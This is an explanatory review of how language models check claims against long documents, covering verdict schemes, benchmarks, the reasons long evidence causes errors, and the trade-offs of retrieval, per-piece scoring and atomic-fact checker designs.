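# Fact-checking against long documents: how robust language models are

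## What is being checked, and against what?

Document-based fact-checking means deciding whether a text supports a claim. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, allow three outcomes: the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or lacks the evidence to do either. People have long done this by hand, but they increasingly use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A checker is any model or system that takes a claim and an evidence document and returns a verdict.

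A reader might check the claim "The port authority cut its diesel use by 12 percent in 2023" against this passage: "The authority's vehicles burned 5.0 million litres of diesel in 2022 and 4.4 million litres in 2023." In a few seconds, the reader can work out that the drop is 0.6 million litres, which is 12 percent of 5.0 million, so the verdict is "supported".

The same claim could be checked against the port authority's 200-page annual report, and the correct verdict would be the same. But the 2022 figure may be in a table on page 38 and the 2023 figure in a paragraph on page 161, with a footnote somewhere else about whether tugboats count as vehicles. The checker now has to find the numbers before doing the same arithmetic. At 400 words a page, the report runs to 80,000 words, or a little over 100,000 tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English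 word). Researchers have mostly studied how well language models cope with longer text separately from whether they notice when someone changes the 12 to a 21.

### The verdict is the last step

Journalists mean more than this by fact-checking. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the process into three stages, which are picking out claims worth checking, searching for evidence, and giving a verdict with a justification that readers can follow. The claim that over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January is worth checking, but the claim that water is wet is not. "I woke up at 7 am today" is also ruled out, because nobody can collect evidence on it. A professional may need hours or days to check a single claim.

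Researchers who want to study only the verdict give the checker its evidence. *FinDVer* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers) of claims about company accounts, contrasts this with the open-domain setting, where a system must first search a large collection. It supplies the document so that the quality of that search does not affect the measurement. When an open-domain system returns a wrong verdict, researchers cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the system misjudged good evidence or never found it. A 200-page document does not fully separate these two errors, because the checker must still find the right page, but researchers at least know what text it had.

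A verdict reached this way is about the document, and it applies to the world only if the document is right. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself. If the port authority misreported its diesel, the claim is supported but false. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests models on claims about novels, which can be right or wrong about the plot even though the events never happened. A claim can also be true but unsupported. In *CourtPressGER*, a collection of rulings and press releases from Germany's highest courts, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) note that the courts' own releases regularly contain dates, case numbers and social background that may be missing from the ruling.

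Language models blur the distinction further, because they may have learned the relevant fact in training or may guess from the wording of the claim. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) tested a model on claims from *HoVer*, a benchmark built on Wikipedia, without giving it any evidence. It got 63.7% right, where guessing between the two verdicts would get 50%. With all the evidence, it got 81.2%. Benchmark builders therefore look for text that the models cannot have seen. Karpinska and colleagues used mostly novels from 2023 and 2024, and Zhao and colleagues used company filings from the first four months of 2024. This protection weakens as newer models train on newer text.

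### FEVER and the short-text tradition

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims assembled when a typical collection held a few hundred. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims that each held a single piece of information. They then altered many of the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from checked it against Wikipedia and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it. Passages that annotators have marked as sufficient to judge a claim are called gold evidence.

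FEVER's claims and evidence are short. The average claim has 9.4 tokens, and only 16.82% of claims require combining several sentences of evidence. For example, checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. The researchers' simple baseline system chose the right verdict 50.91% of the time, against about 33% for guessing, and 31.87% of the time when it also had to return the right evidence. HoVer later used evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles, but the gold evidence was still a handful of sentences. Doing well on such material shows that a checker can compare a few sentences with a claim, but not that it can check a claim against a 200-page report.

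### Three verdicts, often cut to two

FEVER's three verdicts are supported, refuted and not enough evidence. The prompt used in *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic statements drawn from a language model, defines these unusually plainly. "Supported" means that the evidence contains the claim or that the claim follows directly from it. "Refuted" means that something in the evidence is incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 where the claim has 1850. Everything else counts as insufficient evidence, including when the evidence never mentions the subject. Without that rule, a checker would treat every gap in the evidence as a contradiction and overcount false claims.

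Even people find it hard to tell the last two verdicts apart. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships, so the right answer is "not enough evidence". *AVeriTeC* (2023), a benchmark of real-world claims with evidence from the web, lets annotators choose "refuted" when the evidence makes a claim unlikely but doesn't disprove it. Under that rule, they could well mark the Shakira claim "refuted".

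Jiang and colleagues measured how hard it is to tell "refuted" from "not enough evidence". One of their claims is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* in 2010. This doesn't refute the claim, because Bale could have starred in another film that year. (*The Dark Knight* actually came out in 2008, but the label depends on what the evidence says, not on whether it is true.) In a sample of 100 claims, a further annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time. When the researchers merged "refuted" and "not enough evidence" into "not supported", the match rose to 90%.

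A second difficulty is that nobody can mark the passage where evidence is missing. FEVER has no gold evidence for its not-enough-evidence claims, so Thorne and colleagues made training examples by pairing those claims with either a sentence from the nearest Wikipedia page or a random sentence. Such artificial examples are a weak substitute. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) found that a checker that could recognise one artificial kind of insufficiency did not reliably recognise others, and that training on a mixture narrowed the gap without closing it. Systems also do poorly on real claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

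Many studies therefore keep two verdicts. Zhao and colleagues use only supported and refuted claims. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), a test of claims with altered numbers, leaves out a class of "conflicting" claims as too ambiguous. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reduces the differing labels of three datasets to two to compare them. These choices are reasonable, but a test with two verdicts cannot show whether a checker recognises that a document leaves the matter open, which is a common outcome when someone checks a rumour against an annual report. "Not supported" in HoVer is also a wider category than "refuted" in FinDVer, so scores on the two do not measure quite the same thing.

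### Where the documents are long, and how long

In journalism, organisations such as PolitiFact check the statements of public figures, and publishers check their own articles before they print them. The evidence often comes from official documents. For example, the British charity Full Fact uses sources such as government tables and legal documents.

A newer use is checking what language models write. When a model summarises a report, each sentence of the summary is a claim and the report is the evidence document. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, examine automatic checkers on summaries of stories, court judgments and research papers, and *LongNovel* (2026) does something similar for summaries of long stretches of novels. In law, Nagl and colleagues had models draft press releases from German rulings, which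 a court would need to check against the ruling before publishing. In finance, the FinDVer claims concern the quarterly and annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which an investor would consult after reading something doubtful online.

These documents differ enormously in length, which the phrase "long context" obscures. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. Karpinska and colleagues call a model long-context if its window holds at least 128,000 tokens. Aarnes and Setty also describe their subject as long-context fact-checking, but the prompts whose lengths they report average roughly 1,000 to 2,200 tokens. Length varies even among court judgments. The Hong Kong criminal judgments in *HKJudge* (2026) are, on average, about a seventh as long as the German ones.

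| Text | Tokens (average, unless a range) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in FEVER | 9 | Thorne and colleagues |
| Sentence in a Hong Kong judgment | 22 | *HKJudge* |
| Prompt in the altered-number test | 1,000–2,200 | Aarnes and Setty |
| German court press release (roughly a news article) | 1,402 | Nagl and colleagues |
| Hong Kong criminal judgment | 1,632 | *HKJudge* |
| Science fiction story | 6,131 | Mujahid and colleagues |
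| German high-court judgment | 10,810 | Nagl and colleagues |
| Evidence padded with irrelevant text | 2,048–16,384 | Bernardelle and colleagues |
| Company filing | 40,000 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Novel | 127,000 | Karpinska and colleagues |

These token counts are useful only as orders of magnitude, because each family of models splits text into tokens differently. For example, the longest group of texts in *LongNovel*, which mixes Chinese and English, averages about 100,000 tokens when counted with the Chinese model Qwen-3 and about 140,000 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

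### Edits, pairs and scores

To find out what a checker responds to, researchers make controlled edits, which change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Changing "12 percent" to "21 percent" in the diesel claim is a label-flipping edit, because the correct verdict goes from supported to refuted. Changing "12 percent" to "twelve percent" is a label-preserving edit, so the verdict should stay the same. Both are claim-side edits. Changing 4.4 million litres to 4.9 million in the report is an evidence-side edit, and it also flips the correct verdict, provided the old figure doesn't appear elsewhere in the report.

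In an example from Aarnes and Setty, the evidence gives a company's 2020 revenue as 5,000,000 dollars. They change the claim to fifty million, and the model still accepts it. A single failure could be chance, so the method depends on making many such edits and comparing the verdicts before and after.

An original claim and its label-flipped twin form a minimal pair, two nearly identical items with opposite correct verdicts. Karpinska and colleagues collected 1,001 such pairs about 67 books. They count a pair as correct only if the model judges both claims correctly, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs that meet this rule. The rule gives no credit to a checker that answers "supported" every time, which would get 50% of the items right but 0% of the pairs. Random guessing would also get about 50% of the items right, but only about 25% of the pairs, since both guesses must be correct. A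 checker that tends to give both claims in a pair the same answer can therefore score below 25%.

Many tests have no pairs, and an uneven mix of verdicts can then inflate a checker's score. Aarnes and Setty's test has 260 true and 604 false unedited claims, so always answering "false" would be right 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on each class. Always answering "false" would get 0% on the true claims and 100% on the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. With three possible verdicts, always giving the same one would score 33%. *LongNovel* uses balanced accuracy as its main measure.

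Scores of different kinds cannot be converted into one another. A checker that gets 80% of the items right in the ten-pair test makes four mistakes. Its pair accuracy is 60% if those mistakes fall in four different pairs, and 80% if they fall in two. In general, an item accuracy of *a* (at least one half) is compatible with any pair accuracy between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. If mistakes on the two halves of a pair are independent and equally likely, the expected pair accuracy is *a*², or 64% here. A checker that scores 60% on pairs can therefore be better than one that scores 70% on single items.

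## Why is a long document harder to check against than a short passage?

A checker given only the two diesel figures has one piece of arithmetic to do, but a checker given the whole annual report can also fail in six other ways. It can miss the relevant sentence, find only part of the evidence, fail to notice that something is missing, overlook a later correction, use a similar but wrong figure, or answer from memory. These causes overlap, and the evidence that each is distinct ranges from good to almost none.

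### Finding the right sentence

Researchers usually test models on long input with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they plant a sentence in irrelevant text and ask about it. Many models pass easily, but Karpinska and colleagues point out that the planted sentence is easier to pick out because it has nothing to do with the text around it. The question also tends to repeat the sentence's words, which helps the model find it.

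*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the words that a question shares with the sentence that answers it. In one item, the planted sentence places a character next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because it can't find the sentence by matching words. A checker faces the same problem when a claim is about "fuel use" and the report uses the term "bunkering volumes".

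As documents get longer, this kind of search gets harder much faster than the ordinary kind. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that when the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on a standard question-answering task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. The comparison is imperfect because NoLiMa also requires the model to connect the opera house to its city, but both tests used the same lengths.

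Real documents are also full of sentences that look relevant. A port's annual report, for example, may mention fuel a hundred times. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the needed passage in the input and added either random passages or passages that a search had returned for the question. The search results did more harm than the same number of random passages, and the gap grew with the number of passages added.

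*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) gave models a list of random letter strings about 128,000 tokens long and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. When eight near misses, each with one pair swapped, were scattered through the list, it succeeded 1% of the time. When the same near misses were placed next to the correct run, it succeeded 98% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, but their initial accuracy was lower.

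The length of the list did not change, so length alone cannot explain the collapse. The number of tokens alone cannot explain it either. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 strings instead of 26,000 into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 dropped from 92% to 10%. However, random strings are very different from the text of an annual report, and on words taken from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Opus's score only from 61% to 49%. Many failures also came from models running out of the 16,000 tokens they had for their answers, so the test partly measures how much searching a model can do within that limit. Models released since then may well do better.

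### Evidence in several places

In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argue that input length is a poor measure of how hard a task is. They propose two other measures, scope and dispersion. Scope is the minimum amount of information the task needs. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find, and it rises when the information is worded obscurely, separated by irrelevant text, or stated in fewer places.

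Goldman and colleagues illustrate scope and dispersion with questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. Finding the city's population requires one easily found snippet, so both scope and dispersion are low. Counting the syllables in the article requires the entire text but no skill in searching, so scope is high and dispersion is low. Working out whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy requires two snippets from different places, which raises dispersion. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world involves both high scope and high dispersion. They admit that the definitions are informal and that they placed existing benchmarks on the two scales by their own judgement.

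Most claims that people check have a small scope. The diesel claim needs two numbers and a footnote. But its evidence is dispersed in the sense, narrower than Goldman's, that it sits in several distant parts of the document and the verdict needs all of them. That requirement alone makes errors more likely. If a checker finds any one passage 90% of the time, and the chances are independent, it finds all the evidence 81% of the time when the verdict needs two passages, 73% when it needs three and 59% when it needs five.

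Experiments support this less clearly than the arithmetic does. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, put ten invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, filled each model's context window, and varied how the facts were spread. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 coped with every arrangement. GPT-5 mini reported all ten facts when most lay near the beginning and end, and none when they clustered around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the failure to the difficulty of tracking dispersed facts, but the facts were closer together when the model failed than when it succeeded, so position looks like the better explanation.

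Claude Haiku 4.5 is their stronger evidence that spreading the facts out hurts. It got at most 20% of the reasoning questions right when the facts lay near the two ends, where position should have helped. But it also got only 48% right at full length when all the facts were in one paragraph. Each arrangement was tested with one quiz of ten facts, and the answers may all fail together, so the safest reading is that spreading the facts out hurts some models badly and others hardly at all.

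### Showing that something is missing

One sentence can support the claim that a report mentions asbestos, but to support the claim that the report never mentions it, a checker has to read every page. One sentence is enough to refute the second claim, so whether support or refutation takes a full reading depends on the claim. A verdict of "not enough evidence" always takes a full reading, because any unread page might settle the claim.

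Jain and Velingker tested whether a full search is harder in itself. They asked models to find any sequence in a list that met certain conditions, and then to find all such sequences. Each list contained only one, so the correct answer was the same, but asking for "all" requires a model to rule out the rest of the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59%, and from 91% to 20% when it had less room to reason. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 95% to 93%. Opus appeared to improve, but only because it had refused to answer in the easier version. A full search does add difficulty, then, but some models can handle it when the conditions are this simple.

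Models are also surprisingly bad at noticing that text is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A very simple program could do this perfectly. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the whole input averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best average score was 71.2%, on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Three models scored about 99.5% at finding foreign lines inserted into poems, but only 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at identifying lines removed from them.

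These models were from early 2025, and AbsenceBench gave them the original for comparison, which a real checker rarely has. Later work suggests that models also miss omissions when they have to compare meaning rather than exact wording. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare transcripts of medical consultations with the notes written from them. Each flawed note was paired with an intact version, and a judge succeeded if it scored the flawed one lower, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed.

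Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not fix this. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note did help. This replaces a single question about what is missing with a separate question about whether each fact is present. Even so, the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. Someone checking whether a report "mentions no accidents" could likewise look for spills, collisions and injuries in turn, but would still miss any kind of accident not on the list.

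Even reading the whole document may not settle a claim. Suppose a list of conference papers has no title containing "calibrated retrieval". If the list is the complete index, there was no such paper. If it shows only the top 20 search results, or only the main track, there may still have been one. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built thousands of such cases in *When Absence Is Evidence*, keeping the listed facts the same whether or not the list was complete. With plain instructions, three small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B) wrongly answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the list could not settle the question.

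Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut those rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. But when the type of source was the only sign that a list was partial, the models recognised this at most 28% of the time. A checker that makes this mistake labels a claim "refuted" when the correct label is "not enough evidence".

### Later corrections

Suppose page 38 of the port's report gives diesel use in 2022 as 5.0 million litres, but a note on page 190 revises it to 4.8 million. The drop to 4.4 million is then about 8 percent, and the 12 percent claim is false. A checker that stopped at page 38 would have quoted the report accurately and done the arithmetic correctly, but returned the wrong verdict. This also limits the asymmetry above, because one sentence establishes support only if nothing elsewhere in the document revises it.

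There is little controlled evidence for this cause. The closest work concerns law, where one clause often depends on another. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a dataset for searching legal texts with cross-references, sets tasks that require only a little text, but the meaning of that text depends on passages elsewhere. It tests whether a search returns the right passages, not whether a checker gives the right verdict when two passages disagree.

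Correcting a document is riskier when it repeats facts, because the author may update one mention and miss another, leaving the outdated figure in the text. Fox and colleagues found that 574 of 1,791 facts in their clinical notes, or 32%, appeared in more than one place. Goldman and colleagues say repetition makes information easier to find, but this also applies to outdated information.

### Exact details

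A checker can reach the right page and still pick the wrong figure or misread the right one. The port's table may list diesel for vehicles and for vessels, by calendar year and by financial year, in total and per vehicle. "At least 12 percent" is also a different claim from "12 percent". Short passages can cause these errors too, but a long document has more figures that closely resemble the right one.

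Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, sort such errors into five kinds, with examples from safety rules:

- a changed threshold, such as 75 megapascals for 70
- a changed unit, such as 70 bar for 70 megapascals, which is a tenth of the pressure
- a changed scope, such as "all storage systems" for "stationary storage"
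- a changed obligation, such as "should" for "shall"
- a dropped condition, such as "when pressure is above 50 megapascals"

In research on what language models extract from regulations, accuracy on details reportedly falls faster than overall performance as the input grows. That research does not cover how models judge a claim that someone else has written.

Length can also make a model worse at using details it has found. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. When they put about 7,000 tokens of essays between the values and the question, its accuracy fell from 96% to under 40%, although its ability to recite the values exactly dropped by only 8%. In another example, a model repeated that *x*2 equals 100 and then answered that the value of *x*2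 was unknown. Stronger models held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini lost no accuracy on the sum when the filler was up to 30,000 tokens of blank space.

### Answers from memory

If the claim is that Rotterdam is the largest port in Europe and the report doesn't include this, the correct verdict is "not enough evidence". A model may still answer "supported" because it learned the fact in training. It may also reject a claim that matches a revised figure in the report because it learned the old figure.

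The HoVer test without evidence suggests that models can use memory in place of a document, but not that they do so more often when the document is long. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, citing earlier work, write that models rely more on what they learned in training as the input grows. This is plausible, since a model that fails to find the evidence has little else to rely on. To test it properly, researchers need documents that contradict common knowledge. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) plants facts in texts of up to a million characters, using one version that agrees with the real world and another that contradicts it.

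Telling a model to rely only on the document can make it miss facts that are there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili added an instruction to admit when the answer was not in the text. With a full context window, this raised the share of GPT-5 mini's answers without invented information from 73% to 90%, but cut the share of facts it correctly reported from 89% to 72%, because it now said that answers were missing when the text contained them. The share of facts correctly reported by the other three models fell by two points at most.

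### What happens inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose a relevant token has a score of *s* and each of *n* other tokens has a score of zero. The relevant token's weight is then

*w* = e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n*).

With *s* = 8, the weight is 75% among 1,000 other tokens and 3% among 100,000. Restoring it to 75% would require raising *s* by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Training must counteract this effect, but the weight does not have to fall this much in a real model, which has many attention units working in parallel and can score irrelevant tokens far below zero.

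The idea that this dilution causes the errors is conjecture, and the evidence is mixed. Modarressi and colleagues kept their planted sentence within the last 2,000 tokens, so that it stayed close to the question, and found that accuracy still fell as the whole input grew. They attribute the drop to attention. But Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when they blocked the model from attending to any of the filler, which rules out dilution. The only difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. Accuracy also fell when they instead put the evidence right before the question, which rules out distance, so neither dilution nor distance can explain all of the errors.

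Distance matters because a transformer needs to encode each token's position. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* adjusts that encoding according to the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%. The model still scored only 29.1% at 32,000 tokens, so the adjustment only partly solves the problem.

Fu and colleagues offer another explanation for why models miss deleted lines: a deletion leaves no token to attend to. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 35.5% to 52.1%, and two other models improved too. This fits their hypothesis, but the marker also shows where each deletion is, which would make the task easier under almost any explanation.

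Training data may also play a part. Most texts are short, and even in a book, the next word usually depends on the last few paragraphs and rarely on something 300 pages back, so a model may get little practice at linking distant passages. This is a reasonable guess, but to confirm it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on texts with more and fewer such links.

### Would larger windows or search tools solve the problem?

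Some of this difficulty may be temporary. Context windows keep growing, and a checker with a search tool doesn't need to read 200 pages, though these two remedies address different causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near-perfect at finding Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's planted facts up to a million tokens. *UNREAL* reports that a model did better with a few selected passages than with the full text.

| Cause | Larger context window | Search tool |
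|---|---|---|
| Finding | No help once the document fits | Largely removes it if the wording matches |
| Dispersed evidence | Lets all the parts fit | Helps if the checker searches for each part |
| Absence | Makes a full reading possible, but not reliable | Can show that a word is absent, but not a subject |
| Later correction | Lets the correction fit | Helps only if the search returns the correction too |
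| Exact detail | No help | Leaves fewer near matches to confuse |
| Memory | No help | Brings the evidence closer, but the model can still ignore it |

A larger context window therefore keeps documents from being cut off, but doesn't by itself remove any of the six other difficulties. Accuracy can still fall well before the window is full. GPT-5 mini accepts 272,000 tokens, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000.

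Search helps more, especially with claims that one clearly worded passage can settle. It helps least with checking whether something is absent from the document or has been corrected elsewhere in it, because a search returns passages that resemble the query. A note on page 190 headed "Restatement of prior-year figures" may not mention diesel, so a search for "diesel" could miss it. The top 20 results for "asbestos" are the same kind of partial list from which the models in Min and colleagues' study wrongly concluded "no".

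A model that can run programs can handle some of these cases better by using a program to search every line of the report and prove that the word "asbestos" never occurs. But the report may still discuss "hazardous insulation in the old warehouses", and noticing that requires reading and understanding the page.

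## Should a checker read the whole document or search it in pieces?

A checker that reads the whole document may overlook the evidence, but if it reads only search results, the evidence may not be among them. Most designs compromise between the two approaches, and many make several small decisions and then have to combine them.

### The whole document in one prompt

The simplest checker puts the whole document, the claim and definitions of the possible verdicts into one prompt and asks for a verdict. The model receives both diesel figures, the footnote about tugboats and any later correction, because there is no search step that could miss them. However, this approach faces the difficulties with long input described above, and it requires a lot of processing. Checking 40 claims one at a time against the port authority's 100,000-token report means processing four million tokens. Putting all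 40 claims into one prompt cuts this to little more than 100,000, but the model then has to check them all at once.

### Retrieving the most similar passages

A retrieval system cuts the document into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with the claim and ranks the passages by how closely their lists match the claim's list. An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the claim together with each of the top passages and then reorders those passages.

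Mujahid and colleagues use what has become the standard rule for scoring a summary this way. For each summary sentence *s*, the system finds the *K* most similar sentences in the document. It widens each one by the *w* sentences before it and the *w* sentences after it, which gives *K* snippets of up to 2*w* + 1 sentences. A scoring model *M* rates how well each snippet *d*ₖ supports *s*, and the sentence keeps its highest rating:

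score(*s*) = max *M*(*s*, *d*ₖ) over *k* = 1, …, *K*

The score of a summary with *m* sentences is the average of its sentence scores:

score(summary) = [score(*s*₁) + … + score(*s*ₘ)] / *m*

The average can hide a serious error. If 39 sentences score 1 and one flatly false sentence scores 0, the summary still gets 0.975.

Wider snippets usually raise the scores, but the size of the increase depends on the scoring model. On summaries of European court judgments, going from *w* = 0 to *w* = 2 raised the average rating from 0.36 to 0.64 with AlignScore, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 with SummaC-Conv. Mujahid and colleagues had no human verdicts on these summaries, so the extra sentences may have supplied real support or may just have made AlignScore more lenient.

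A more basic flaw is that the maximum can't combine partial evidence from two snippets. The port's two diesel figures are on pages 38 and 161. Neither page shows a 12 percent drop on its own, so *M* might rate each 0.3. The maximum is then 0.3 and the checker rejects a true claim, although a snippet with both figures might have scored close to 1. Raising *K* doesn't help because *M* still rates each snippet separately, and *w* would have to span 123 pages to fit both figures in one snippet. In line with this, Mujahid and colleagues found that on stories and court judgments, ratings fell for sentences whose meaning overlapped with many parts of the document.

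Taking the maximum score also hides contradictions. If the claim is that the vehicles burned 5.0 million litres in 2022, page 38 fully supports it, so the near-zero score for the correction on page 190 doesn't affect the result.

The checker can avoid both problems by putting all the retrieved passages into one prompt and asking for a single verdict, provided the search has found every relevant passage.

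### Scoring every piece

To avoid missing the right passage, a checker can compare the claim with every piece of the document and pass it if any piece supports it. This applies the maximum rule to yes-or-no verdicts instead of ratings. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation because it cuts documents into 15-sentence pieces and keeps only the five best matches. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another checks these first. If its confidence that the evidence supports the claim is above 99%, the checker accepts that verdict. Otherwise, the checker uses a larger language model. The claim passes if at least one document supports it.

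Under this rule, each extra piece gives a false claim another chance. Suppose the checker cuts the port's report into 50 pieces of 2,000 tokens, and each piece has a 2% chance of wrongly appearing to support a false claim. If these errors are independent, the claim passes with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A checker that is right 98% of the time on each piece therefore accepts about 64% of false claims. Lowering that to 5% would require an error rate of about one piece in a thousand.

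Keeping only the five best matches lowers the share of false claims that get through to 10% if the error rate per piece stays at 2%. That rate will probably rise, because those five pieces most resemble the claim and are the easiest to mistake for support. At 10% per piece, 41% of false claims would get through.

The opposite problem arises when everything has to pass. Suppose a summary contains 40 true statements, and the checker correctly accepts each one 98% of the time. If the summary passes only when all 40 do, it passes with probability

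0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45,

so the checker rejects more than half of all perfect summaries. To accept 95% of them, it would need to be right about 99.87% of the time on each statement.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a checker that misreads a claim is likely to misread it the same way against every piece. In an extreme case, 96% of false claims might never fool the checker, while the other 4% fool it on half the pieces. The error rate per piece is still 2%, but the checker now accepts about 4% of false claims instead of 64%. But it accepts those claims almost every time, so running it again won't expose the mistake. If errors clustered this way, far more than 45% of perfect summaries would also pass. The error rate per piece is therefore a poor guide to how often the whole checker is wrong, and researchers have to measure that directly.

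Errors do seem to accumulate in practice. In *LongNovel*, a summary passes only if every segment passes. Splitting the work into pieces reduced DeepSeek-v3's performance to chance but left GPT-5.2-chat's about the same. The researchers suggest that the weaker model's errors added up.

### Breaking the claim into atomic facts

The pieces can also be pieces of the claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave this approach its best-known form. They asked language models for biographies and split each one into atomic facts, which are short statements that each hold one piece of information. Sentences are too coarse for this, because 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported information. For a biography *y*, the score is

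*f*(*y*) = (atomic facts in *y* that the source supports) / (atomic facts in *y*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the biographies it writes, leaving out the requests it declines. The average number of facts per biography ranged from 26 for InstructGPT to 41 for Perplexity AI, which uses a search engine. Human annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia, and the resulting scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI.

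This cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages for each fact and has a language model judge it. Its estimates of the overall score had an error rate below 2%. An average can be this accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted facts cancel out wrongly rejected ones. The result is a good reason to use the automatic version to rank models, but a much weaker reason to trust its verdict on a single claim.

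The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but an annual report that restates last year's figures doesn't. An investor will also care more about a wrong profit figure than a wrong office address.

Splitting works well for a claim such as "the authority cut its diesel use and opened a second terminal", since each half has its own evidence. It doesn't help with the 12 percent, a single fact that needs two figures. Some facts also need more than a few passages. Min and colleagues looked at 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported facts and found that seven could be identified only by reading the entire Wikipedia page, often because the page omitted something it should have mentioned if it were true.

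Splitting text into separate sentences or claims can also cause errors. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, give the example of a sentence that begins "This dramatic increase is due to", which makes no sense without the previous sentence about solar cells. Their system links such sentences to the earlier ones they depend on and checks them against the same sources. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, split peer reviews of scientific papers into claims. The small model they used scored only 0.45 out of 1 for putting exactly one assertion in each claim, and 0.52 for writing claims that can be understood on their own.

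### An encoder that marks unsupported words

Language models that write text are slow and expensive checkers. An encoder is a smaller model that labels a text without writing anything. Many encoders accept only about 8,000 tokens, so a system that uses one has to truncate or split longer documents.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, extended an encoder's input length to 32,000 tokens. The encoder reads the document, the user's question and a model's answer, in that order, and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. A run of unsupported tokens becomes a highlighted phrase. To teach the encoder to use distant text, they took long documents and hid words in the second half that also appeared in the first, so that it had to look back thousands of tokens to fill them in.

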